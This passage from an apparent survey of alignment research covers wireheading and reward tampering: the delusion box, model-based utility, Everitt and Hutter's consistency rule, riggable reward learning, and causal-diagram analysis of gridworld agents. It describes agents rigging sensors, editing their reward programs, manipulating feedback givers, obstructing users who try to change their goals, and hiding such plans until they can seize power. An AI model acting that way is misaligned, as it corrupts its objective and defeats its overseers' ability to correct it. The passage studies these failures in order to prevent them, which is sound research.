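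The first commenter did not object to such knowledge outside a contest, and would want a commercial safety product to contain plenty of it. Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know the product's field. It described HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool for those engineers, which would detect and correct unexpected changes in the meaning of features once a system is in use. The commenter accepted this explanation. It is a good defence of the benchmark, but it makes the claim more modest, because the method still depends partly on the engineers' judgment.

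Another objection is that asking people does not scale. EffiSciences describes human monitoring as slow, expensive and not completely reliable, because a person may not realise what a program is doing until it makes a dangerous mistake. Aligned AI replies that one answer about an ambiguous picture clarifies the program's goal, and so also settles how to classify many other pictures. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining interpretations, for example, ten answers are enough to choose among 1,024.

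The number of questions is therefore less of a problem than whether people can answer them. Anyone can see whether a face matches its caption. But a picture of a convincing smile could show someone who is happy or someone who only looks happy, and a person can't tell which any better than the program can. Someone who answers "the expression" in HappyFaces has chosen a smile detector with all the faults of Hibbard's.

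Armstrong and colleagues expected that the agent would eventually select the right goal itself, but left this to later papers. Daniels and colleagues give a limited example in a test of measurement tampering. A model learns from cases where the measurements of an outcome are accurate. It then has to tell real successes from fake ones when an agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a failure. About 10% of the apparent successes in the harder cases are fake.

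To work out which of ACE's two heads tracks the real outcome, the researchers use the fact that the agent in these tests never tampers when the outcome is good. The heads can therefore disagree in only one way, so the researchers trust the head that predicts failure. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one. The best existing method, which looks for measurements that contradict one another, scored 0.985 on one task and 0.961 on another. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the first task and did worse on the second, though still much better than two simpler methods. Since ACE doesn't use contradictions between measurements, it might still work against an agent that leaves none.

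The rule for choosing the head is close to a syntactic definition, because it refers to the direction of the disagreement and not to what makes an outcome good. It works only if errors all run one way, but smiles mislead in both directions, so the rule would count a happy person who isn't smiling as unhappy.

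## A chess agent barred from actions that distort its evidence

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed a test of form for an agent that learns its goal from reward. The test forbids actions that would distort the evidence about that goal, and it doesn't depend on errors all running in the same direction. They were responding to an earlier result about what idealised agents do when they can control their own observations.

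### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) adds a device called a delusion box to the standard model of an agent and its environment. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program that the box uses to turn the true observation into the one the agent receives. The box changes nothing until the agent reprograms it. Like the box, the picture in front of the camera and the taxi's faulty receiver alter what the agent observes.

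Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. A reinforcement learning agent would program it to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

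P > Pr̄ + (1 − P), which gives P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.6 honestly has to be about 71% sure that the box exists. A more successful agent has to be surer, but exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary, so greater success delays the outcome but does not prevent it.

A goal-seeking agent gains utility when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it gains more the sooner this happens. The box can show it those observations almost at once. A prediction-seeking agent gains utility by predicting its next observation, so it would have the box produce something predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would mostly leave the box alone, because it looks for observations that eliminate as many hypotheses about the world as possible and learns very little from a sequence it wrote itself.

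Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learning agent to a human drug user, except that the agent can still perceive the world accurately, because it needs to falsify only its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can alter the agent's code. Under simplified conditions, the reinforcement learning agent's best strategy is then the same as that of an agent that cares only about keeping its code intact, because only a change to its code could interrupt its reward. Cohen's agent also protects its supply of reward when it takes power to protect its camera.

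They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent would avoid the box, but it would have no goal other than knowledge, and most people who build a machine want it to do something in particular.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

The utility of all three agents that use the box depends on what they observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent instead first infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of his sight but who he believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. His judgment comes from his mental model, so he has a motive to avoid any delusion that would make the model less accurate.

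The agent is usually unsure about the hidden state of the world, which Hibbard calls z. If h is the history of its actions and observations and q is the model it has learned, the utility of the history is an average over the possible states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z).

He worked through two small examples. In one, the world consists of three true-or-false variables, and the agent sees two of them and gains utility by matching the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. The agent can overwrite what it sees, but it would then lose track of the pattern, and its guesses would gradually get worse. In the other example, the agent has to predict a variable that can change only every fourth step. Its accuracy averages 0.875 if it keeps watching, since it is always right on the other three steps and right half the time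 on the fourth, but falls to 0.5 if it deludes itself.

Both agents avoid the box because they need information. Hibbard points out that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would no longer need to observe that world. Such an agent would have no reason to avoid the box but would also gain nothing from using it. He acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about agents in general.

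The utility function also has to refer to things in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and having the agent find the part of its model that matches, though there may be no match. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he adds that an inaccurate model would cause simpler disasters than wireheading, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself. But even with a perfectly accurate model, a specification of happy people might pick out videos of them.

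Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI to maximise any continuous utility function of its history, not only a sum of rewards, and prove that an optimal policy exists. They mention AI alignment as one reason to let users specify the utility function. Such an agent can still delude itself, because its utility function may depend only on its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has this kind of function and uses the delusion box.

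### Two sets of beliefs

Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that is as easy to instruct as a reinforcement learning agent but, like Hibbard's, has goals about the world. In 2016 they proposed value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function.

The main example is a chess-playing agent. A referee looks at the board and issues a true reward, which is 1 if the agent has won and −1 if it has lost. The agent sees this reward only through a sensor. A working sensor passes the reward on unchanged, but one that has been tampered with might show 1 whatever the referee decides. The state s includes both the board position and the sensor's condition.

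The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B covers what will happen. B(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r|s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state.
- C covers what is good. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Each u predicts exactly one reward in each state, namely u(s), so C(r|s) is the total probability of all the functions that give s the value r.

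B predicts what the sensor will show, and C predicts what an undistorted sensor would show. Everitt and Hutter assume that the two agree whenever the sensor is undistorted. If the agent rigs the sensor to show 1, B(1|s) rises to 1, but C(1|s) stays at the probability that the state is really worth 1, which may be much lower.

Their rule is that the agent may take an action a only if

B(r|s) = C(r|s)

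for every reward r and every state s that a might lead to. They call such actions consistency preserving.

This is a syntactic test because it only compares probabilities that the agent already has. The designers don't have to refer to chess, specify which outcomes people prefer, or work out which part of a neural network represents the sensor. An auditor can similarly detect a problem by comparing the cash in a shop's till with the stock that has left its shelves, whatever the shop sells.

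### Why rigging the sensor no longer pays

The agent values an action by the formula

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) B(r|s) C(u|s,r) u(s),

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions. C(u|s,r) is the probability the agent will give to u after observing reward r in state s. In other words, it judges each outcome by the goal it will believe in afterwards.

On its own, this formula is no improvement on reinforcement learning. Once the agent has observed r, the only functions still possible are those that give the state a value of r, so the agent will believe the state is worth r whichever of them is true. The formula then becomes Σ B(s|a) B(r|s) r, which is the expected reward, as long as each reward the agent might see is predicted by at least one function.

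The rule changes this. For any state s and function u, the proof goes as follows:

1. Collect the terms that involve the reward: Σ B(r|s) C(u|s,r), summed over r.
2. For a permitted action, B(r|s) equals C(r|s), so the sum is Σ C(r|s) C(u|s,r).
3. By Bayes' rule, C(u|s,r) = C(u) C(r|s,u) / C(r|s). The two C(r|s) terms cancel and leave Σ C(u) C(r|s,u).
4. The function u predicts one reward in s with certainty, so C(r|s,u) is 1 for that reward and 0 for the rest. The sum is C(u).

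Putting this back into the formula gives

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s).

The agent now judges each state by its current beliefs about the true utility function rather than by reward, so it can't make an action look better by arranging the evidence that will follow.

The agent can still learn. Step 4 means only that it can't expect, on average, to change its mind in a particular direction. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't affect anyone's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Self-delusion is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. The idea comes from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which showed that an agent still learning its values may have a motive to manipulate the process, because its current values conflict with the ones it may learn. Everitt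 and Hutter call his principle conservation of expected ethics.

An agent could instead maximise the last formula directly, but it would learn nothing about its goal if C(u) never changed. If C(u) changed after every reward, the agent would pursue a slightly different goal each time, so its present self would have a reason to stop the learning. The longer formula avoids this conflict because it already accounts for future beliefs.

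### Losing on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the rule with two positions, one neutral and one in which the agent has lost. Of the two candidate utility functions, the true one, u₁, gives the neutral position 0 and the lost position −1, while u₂ gives them 0 and 1. The agent assigns the functions probabilities C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3.

Without the rule, the agent's best plan is to lose and rig the sensor to show 1. Only u₂, the goal that is easier to satisfy, assigns a reward of 1 to a lost position, so the agent would then be certain that u₂ is the true function. The plan therefore has a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent could rig the sensor in either position, but this one has to lose as well because neither function assigns a reward of 1 to the neutral position.

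The rule forbids the plan, because B(1|s) is 1 and C(1|s) is only 1/3. With an honest sensor, the neutral position is worth 0 and the lost position is worth

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

The constrained agent therefore chooses the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter remark that two delusions also satisfy the rule in this example. One always shows 0, and the other swaps 1 and −1. Their definition supports this for the neutral position, where both functions predict 0 and any delusion that leaves 0 unchanged will pass. It doesn't seem to support it for the lost position, where C gives −1 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3:

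| Sensor | Probability of showing −1, 0, 1 in the lost position | Allowed when lost? | Allowed when neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes | Yes |
| Always shows 0 | 0, 1, 0 | No | Yes |
| Swaps 1 and −1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | No | Yes |
| Always shows 1 | 0, 0, 1 | No | No |

The slip doesn't change the agent's choice, since losing with an honest sensor, though allowed, is still worth less than the neutral position. But what the rule allows depends on the exact probabilities. If the agent considered u₁ and u₂ equally likely, the swapped sensor would show each reward half the time, as an honest one would, and the rule would allow the swap.

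### The experiment

Everitt and Hutter also tested the rule in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensors. One sensor reported the reward accurately, one reversed its sign, one always showed −3, and one always showed 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The agent could choose which state to enter.

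The reinforcement learning agent always chose a state whose sensor showed 3. The constrained agent had to work out C before it could apply the rule, so the researchers gave it two states with accurate sensors. In such a state, B(r|s) must equal the total probability of the utility functions that predict r. One state therefore gives seven equations, one for each possible reward, which is too few to determine ten unknown probabilities. With two well-chosen states, the agent recovered C very accurately.

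Under most settings, the rule allowed only states with accurate sensors. It usually excluded even the reversed sensor because the prior was not symmetrical, which fits the calculation for the lost chess position. The simulation shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. It provides little evidence about whether they would hold for a real agent, because the researchers built the simulated world to satisfy them.

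### When the agent acts again

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The agent never gets to act on what it has learned, which is when a false belief about its goal would matter most.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, adapted the rule for longer sequences. The agent may follow a plan only if, for every possible reward function, the probability it expects to assign later equals the probability it assigns now. They acknowledge that sometimes no plan will pass. If one part of the agent learns the goal and another part can predict exactly what it will learn, the planning part expects a change of belief even when all the evidence is honest. For such cases, they suggest comparing the expected belief with what it would be under some default plan.

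A plan can also pass this kind of test and still corrupt the goal. To explain why, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Being a banker earns 10 points and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. The child would even give up two points to ask her, although this leaves it worse off in either career, because it would end up with 8 points as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, and tests based on expected beliefs are designed to detect it.

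Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable, meaning the child can't shift the expected result by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, the child's goal still depends on which of them it asked rather than on any fact about which career is right.

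Their chess example shows what an agent could do with this freedom. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the reversal passes the test. Losing is much easier than winning, so an agent that wins half its games but can lose 99% of them on purpose would raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99 by reversing the reward.

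Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, described a version involving people. An agent that learns its values by asking questions could build a robot that predicts how people are about to answer and rewires them to give the opposite answer. If both answers were equally likely at first, the expected result doesn't change.

Everitt and Hutter's original rule is stricter than conservation of expected ethics, because the whole distribution of rewards has to match in every state. The rule would still allow the swapped sensor if u₁ and u₂ were equally likely. In the one-step setting, the agent gains nothing by swapping, since the last formula gives the same value with either sensor. If the agent could act again afterward, it might want to learn the reversed goal because that goal was easier.

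They give two reasons not to worry much about delusions that pass. Tampering with a sensor usually takes deliberate effort, so an agent with no incentive to do it probably won't. Altering a signal also can't add information to it, and they expect the agent to prefer being better informed. The second reason doesn't apply to the swap, since anyone who knows about it can reverse it and recover all the information. The one-step formula also gives the agent no credit for information.

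Armstrong and colleagues propose a stronger condition, which they call uninfluenceability. The true reward function must depend only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. This would exclude the reversed chess reward and the rewired people. The condition is about causes, so researchers can check it with diagrams of what affects what, whereas Everitt and Hutter's rule needs only the agent's beliefs.

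### Sensors that fail on their own

The rule depends on B and C agreeing whenever the sensor is accurate. In the simulation, two states with an accurate sensor were enough to ensure this. A real agent might need many more, and its designers would have to be certain that the sensor was accurate in each one. Everitt and Hutter suggest running the agent in situations where it could not be deluding itself.

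They also consider starting from C and calculating B, which would require the designers to specify how every state distorts the reward. But designers who could do that would hardly need the rule, because they could tell the agent to maximise the undistorted reward.

Another assumption is that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Everitt and Hutter consider this very natural, since people who train agents assume that the agent receives the reward they send. But the taxi's receiver reported arrival a street too early without any tampering, and human judges make mistakes too. In this model each utility function predicts its reward with certainty, so a single wrong reward would reduce the probability of the true function to zero. A practical version would have to allow for errors and distinguish accidental ones from those caused by the agent's tampering.

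### A utility function that approves of rigging

The most serious difficulty appears in an appendix to the 2016 paper. The proof shows that the constrained agent cares about states and not about evidence. But the condition of the sensor is part of the state, so a utility function can assign value to a rigged sensor. Everitt and Hutter give the example

u_RL(s) = d_s(u′(s)),

where u′(s) is the reward that the referee issues and d_s is whatever the sensor does to it. According to this function, a state is worth the reward that the sensor shows. It is a perfectly legitimate function of the state, so basing utility on a model of the world doesn't exclude it.

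This is the same degenerate explanation as with the videos. If the referee's rewards follow u′, no reward can be evidence against u_RL, whether or not the sensor is accurate.

Suppose the chess agent gives u_RL a probability of w and divides the rest between u₁ and u₂. In a neutral position with the sensor rigged to show 1, u₁ and u₂ assign the state 0, but u_RL assigns it 1. The formula from the proof therefore values this state at w, compared with 0 for the same position with an unrigged sensor. For any w above 0, rigging the sensor looks better to the agent than leaving it alone.

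At this point, the rigged sensor will certainly show 1, so B(1|s) is 1, while C(1|s) is only w. The two differ by 1 − w, so the rule still forbids rigging the sensor as long as the agent gives any weight to u₁ or u₂. But if w reaches 1, B and C agree in every state, the rule allows every action, and the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

Everitt and Hutter suggest that functions like u_RL may have too low a prior ever to matter. That is possible, but the training does not keep w low. As with the taxi's receiver, accurate rewards leave the odds between u₁ and u_RL unchanged, and a faulty one counts only against u₁. B and C also can't be expected to match exactly when an agent has learned its beliefs from data, so a working version would need to tolerate small differences. If it accepted differences of up to 5%, it would permit the rigged sensor once w reached 95%.

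Only the prior counts against u_RL, and the designers have to supply it. They could exclude every utility function that depends on the sensor's condition, and Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent then has no incentive to wirehead. But the designers would have to know which parts of the agent's internal state represent the sensor, and the rule was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

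### Counting every part of the world

Everitt and Hutter offer a tentative fix that does not require locating the sensor. They represent the state as a long string of ones and zeros, apply the same scoring rule to every short stretch of the string, and add up the scores. They call a function built this way a convolutional utility function. One such function might give one point for each stretch that represents a happy person. The sensor takes up only a small part of the string, so rigging it should have little effect on the total. They prove that if rigging the sensor changes the total by at most ε, the agent's incentive to rig it is at most about ε.

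The repair has the right aim, since it tries to formalize the idea that a measurement is small and the real goal is large. Everitt and Hutter list three assumptions behind it: the layout of the agent's internal state resembles the layout of the world, people care about all parts of the world roughly equally, and the delusion affects only a small part of the state.

The first assumption is hard to check in a neural network whose internal state the designers can't read. The second doesn't fit the chess example, where the goal concerns a single board. A function that gave a point for every winning position would encourage the agent to fill the world with chessboards.

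A convolutional function doesn't fit human happiness well either. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report cites a thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which one happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. They write that most people find this repulsive because it lacks variety and growth. A convolutional function can't account for that lack because it scores each short stretch without regard to the others, so a trillion identical copies of the experience score a trillion times as much as one.

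The repair also fails to exclude the degenerate explanation. One permitted function gives a point for every stretch of the string that represents a sensor showing 1. As long as the world contains only one such sensor and the rewards are zeros and ones, this function predicts every reward correctly. Rigging the sensor adds only one point, which is tiny compared with the possible total for a whole world but equals the largest reward the agent has ever received. A capable agent could earn far more by manufacturing sensors that show 1, much as Hibbard's machine could have manufactured tiny smiles.

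The assumption that a delusion changes little of the world is least plausible when the reward comes from people's contentment, because the people are then part of the sensor. Drugging a whole population would change about as much of the world as improving their lives, so the size of the change would not distinguish the two.

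## A gridworld robot and the causal diagram of its reward

The consistency rule for the chess agent concerns only the agent's beliefs. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues instead diagrammed the causal links between an agent's actions and its reward, and searched for paths that bypass the task.

Their running example is a gridworld, a simulated world made of square tiles. It contains one diamond and three rocks, which a robot can push around. The user wants the diamond in a goal area and wants the rocks kept out of it. At each step the robot receives the reward

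d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

The user initially sets d = 1 and r = −1. Each setting is also a tile on the grid, and its value flips between −1 and 1 when the robot stands on it. The two tiles represent the reward program, which a capable robot might find a way to edit.

Suppose, to keep the sums short, that only the reward at the last step counts and that the robot has time for any of these plans:

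| Plan | Final value of r | Reward received | Score under the user's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver the diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip r, then deliver only the diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip r, then deliver everything | 1 | 4 | −2 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the last plan, which leaves the user worse off than if the robot had done nothing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that a reward maximiser will rewire its reward whenever it can, if doing so guarantees more reward than any honest action can earn. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a capable agent would hide this plan until, like Cohen's agent, it could take power.

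### How to read the diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. A square node represents a decision the agent makes. A round node, called a chance node, represents anything else that varies, such as the position of a rock. A diamond-shaped node, called a utility node, represents a number, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a direct effect on that node. An arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

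*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts. Its decision is which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks. Another path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks, because opinions affect what people click on.

To find out whether the system has an incentive to control those opinions, imagine that it could choose how its posts affect them while every other effect of the posts stayed the same. If that choice would change the expected number of clicks, however well the system was already doing, the incentive exists. *Agent Incentives* proves that the diagram allows such an incentive on a node X exactly when it contains a path

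decision → … → X → … → utility.

If the diagram is correct and has no such path, the incentive can't exist, because either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, and control over X is therefore worth nothing. If there is such a path, the proof shows only that some set of numbers would create the incentive, so the incentive is possible but not certain.

The user's opinions lie on such a path. The system might therefore show posts that provoke strong emotions, because emotional users are easier to predict. Its designers could reward it instead for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from the changed opinions to the utility, so the system gains nothing by changing them.

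For the robot, let A be its action, S the positions of everything on the grid, P the settings of the reward program and R the reward, with a number for the time step. Two of the paths are

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → P₂ → R₂.

The robot uses the upper path when it moves the objects and the lower path when it changes the program. Everitt and colleagues call an incentive to use a path like the lower one a tampering incentive. They make an exception for nodes that affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. Such a node is useful only as a source of information, so a robot that wipes a dirty camera lens to see better is not tampering.

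### Why Everitt stopped saying "wireheading"

Everitt came to prefer more specific terms. The broadest is reward hacking, which covers every case where the observed reward differs from the true one. It includes both tampering and gaming. He uses "gaming" to mean exploiting a flaw in the reward process without changing it. Everitt and colleagues divide tampering by whether the agent changes the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the function's inputs.

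His reason is that anyone can see roughly how tampering with a reward function differs from tampering with an observation, even without full definitions, whereas "wireheading" could mean either. In his terms, Armstrong's wireheading is tampering with the measurement of a goal. The project began as an attempt to sort the different types of "wireheading", an idea Everitt and Hutter credited to Toby Ord in 2018.

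The new categories overlap somewhat. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a faked input can also count as gaming, because a better reward function would have checked whether the input was real. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, still uses "wireheading" for an agent that interferes with the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm, for example by overwriting a value in memory. Everitt and colleagues classify a very similar case as tampering with the reward function. In their example, a program that manages a computer system discovers a variable that controls its reward, raises it enormously, and starts encrypting the system so that nobody can lower it again.

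### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get around most defences of its reward program, such as locking it away or encrypting it, so they would rather remove the agent's reason to tamper with it. They propose that the agent predict the outcome of each plan and score that outcome with its current reward function, rather than the one it would have after carrying out the plan. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

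In the gridworld, the robot would judge every plan by the last column of the table. Flipping r and delivering everything now scores −2 instead of 4, so the robot delivers the diamond. In the diagram, an arrow P₁ → R₂ replaces the arrow P₂ → R₂. The robot would still benefit if P₁ were different, but it can't change P₁, which comes before its first action.

For this to work, the agent has to be able to evaluate the reward function for situations it hasn't visited. The designers can arrange this in the gridworld by giving the robot the formula and telling it which tiles are the settings. An agent that learns to predict reward from experience doesn't have the same protection. After walking over the tiles a few times by accident, it would correctly predict that flipping r increases its reward, and it would start doing so on purpose.

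Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the remedy in a version of the gridworld modelled on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the robot changes the rules by pushing words. An ordinary agent quickly learned to push the reward word and then collect rocks. An agent that judged by the current rule left the word alone. The ordinary agent earned more reward but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

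#### When the reward function changes anyway

In the table, flipping r and then delivering only the diamond scores 1 under the current settings, the same as delivering the diamond directly. But once r is 1, the robot's reward function favours rocks, so it would go on to deliver those too. The designers have to decide whether the robot should take this into account when it plans.

If it does, it knows that flipping r will lead to a score of −2 and avoids the tile. The drawback appears when the user decides that rocks are welcome after all and comes to change the setting. The robot expects −2 by its present standard if the user succeeds and 1 if the user fails, so it has a reason to get in the way. This incentive follows the path

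A₁ → P₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃,

where the reward at the end is the one that the first action serves. The path runs through the robot's own later action, but that action may serve a different goal, so Everitt and colleagues treat it as another agent's.

The alternative is a robot that plans as if its reward function would never change. This removes the arrow P₂ → A₂ from the robot's model of the world, though not from the world itself. The robot has no incentive to flip r, resist the user, or avoid the tile. If the tile lies on the shortest route to the diamond, the robot walks over it, starts to favour rocks, and ends with the same −2 as the robot that tampered deliberately.

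*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive depends on whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something, while an intention depends on why the agent chose its policy. The robot that takes the shortest route has neither an incentive nor an intention to flip r, but the user still gets a goal area full of rocks. Designers could add a penalty for stepping on the tiles, but Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone could reliably write such penalties for a more complicated world.

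A robot that ignores future changes to its reward function can also do permanent harm. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent whose reward is the number of diamonds it makes. The agent understands that the user wants only a million and will try to change its reward function after that. It still starts a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop, because more diamonds mean more reward under its current reward function.

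### The expert and the fool

If designers train the reward function on people's feedback while the agent works, the agent can tamper with the feedback instead. To show how, Everitt and colleagues add two characters to the gridworld. The user's true values of d and r are now each 1 or −1 at random, and the robot doesn't know them. One character is an expert who tells the robot the correct values, and the other is a fool who is happy with anything and says both are 1. A simple reward model uses the values given by whichever character the robot asks.

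With one diamond and three rocks, a robot that asks the expert and delivers only what the user wants earns on average

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

A robot that asks the fool delivers everything and always receives 4. The true value of its deliveries averages zero, because each object is as likely to be unwanted as wanted. The robot has doubled its reward while becoming useless. In a more serious example, an agent invents a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, and gives its user an unlimited supply.

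The problem path runs from the action to the feedback, then through the learned reward function to the reward. Everitt and colleagues describe three ways to remove it.

The simplest approach is for the agent to judge plans by the reward function it has learned so far and ignore the effect of future feedback. Ignoring it matters because a robot that anticipated changes to its goal would run away from both the expert and the fool if they chased it. A robot that ignores such changes has no reason to seek out either, so it learns from whichever it happens to meet. The designers therefore have to make sure it usually meets the expert.

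Another remedy makes the reward depend directly on the user's true values, which the robot never sees, and treats feedback only as evidence about them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this approach, called uninfluenceable learning. A robot that knows the fool always gives the same answer learns nothing from that answer. Delivering everything is then worth 0 on average and asking the expert is worth 2, so the robot asks the expert. But the designers have to specify how likely each piece of feedback is in every situation, including those where somebody has manipulated the person giving it. The robot can't learn these probabilities from data, because it never observes the true values. If the designers wrongly treat the expert and the fool as equally reliable, the robot may ask both and average their answers.

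In the remaining proposal, the robot works out what feedback people would have given it if it had followed a policy known to be safe, and judges its actual plans by that feedback. Suppose the safe policy stays in the left half of the grid, where only the expert lives. Even if the robot has met the fool while exploring, the fool's answer doesn't count, because the robot would never have heard it under the safe policy. Nothing the robot does now can change this hypothetical feedback, so the causal diagram no longer has a path from the robot's action to the standard it uses to judge its plans. The designers need a policy that they know is safe and an agent that can reason accurately about what would have happened under it.

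### Fake diamonds

In the last version of the gridworld, the reward function receives only a view of the nine tiles on and around the robot. One special tile adds a fake diamond to this view, and the fake moves with the robot like a picture taped to a camera lens. The robot gets the most reward by memorising the way to the goal area, covering its whole view with fake diamonds, and then going there blind.

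If C is the condition of the camera and O is what it shows, the path is

A₁ → C₂ → O₂ → R₂.

Hibbard's remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's model of the world. This removes the arrow O₂ → R₂, and the reward depends instead on S₂, the state the agent believes it will bring about. A fake diamond adds one to the old reward but nothing to the new one, because the robot knows the goal area is still empty. The camera now affects the reward only through the robot's later actions, so the robot's only incentive regarding the camera is to keep its view clear.

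The robot would also gain nothing by altering its memory so that it later believes the goal area is full. Like the system Byrnes proposed, it judges that plan by what it now expects to happen.

### A test with learning agents

For years these remedies were mainly theory and small demonstrations. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds the idea of judging by current values into standard learning algorithms.

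Their agent starts with experience that contains no hacking and learns to estimate how much reward a given way of behaving will earn. Later, whenever a reward differs noticeably from its prediction, the agent trains one copy of itself with the new experience and one without, then scores both with its current estimate. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

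In their version of the rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. A copy that learns about the switch starts pushing rocks. Rocks are still bad under the estimate, so that copy scores lower and the agent never learns to exploit the switch. The researchers tested seven tasks, four in gridworlds and three with simulated moving bodies, and ran each ten times. The ordinary algorithms hacked their reward, while the new agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

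They also prove that if the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the agent rejects any experience that would lower its true performance by more than 2ε. For example, suppose ε is 1 and the true performance is 10 without the experience and 7 with it. The estimate is then at least 9 without the experience and at most 8 with it, so the agent still ranks the two correctly.

The guarantee depends on a good estimate, which the agent gets only from clean data. Without early training on such data, the agent did no better than the ordinary algorithm. A much simpler precaution, freezing the reward model after the early training, also matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks. Freezing failed badly where the frozen model contained errors, so the extra comparison has some value, but these tasks don't show that it is usually necessary.

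Faked inputs were harder to handle. In one gridworld, the agent is meant to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only after the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

### Who decides which node is the world

In the tomato task, the researchers knew which part of the simulation was the real garden. Designers need the same knowledge to draw the causal diagram. The paths A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → P₂ → R₂ have the same shape, and there is an incentive on both S₂ and P₂ under the criterion from *Agent Incentives*. Only the designers' labels distinguish doing the task from tampering. If the designers mistook the camera's picture for the state of the world, a plan to fake the picture would appear on the approved path.

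*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its method requires knowing the causal relationships, though many of them follow from how the designers built the system. The method also can't compare the strength of two incentives. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this type of analysis descriptive because it starts from a given diagram. Armstrong similarly criticizes definitions that belong to one particular diagram.

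Labels are much harder to choose for happiness than for rocks. Suppose a system earns reward when people are content. If the designers label contentment as the state of the world, a drug that produces it lies on the approved causal path. If they label contentment as a measurement of something else, such as a good life, the drug is tampering, but they then need a node for a good life and a way to score it. Everitt and colleagues classify their happiness drug as tampering with feedback, though a pure hedonist would dispute that classification.

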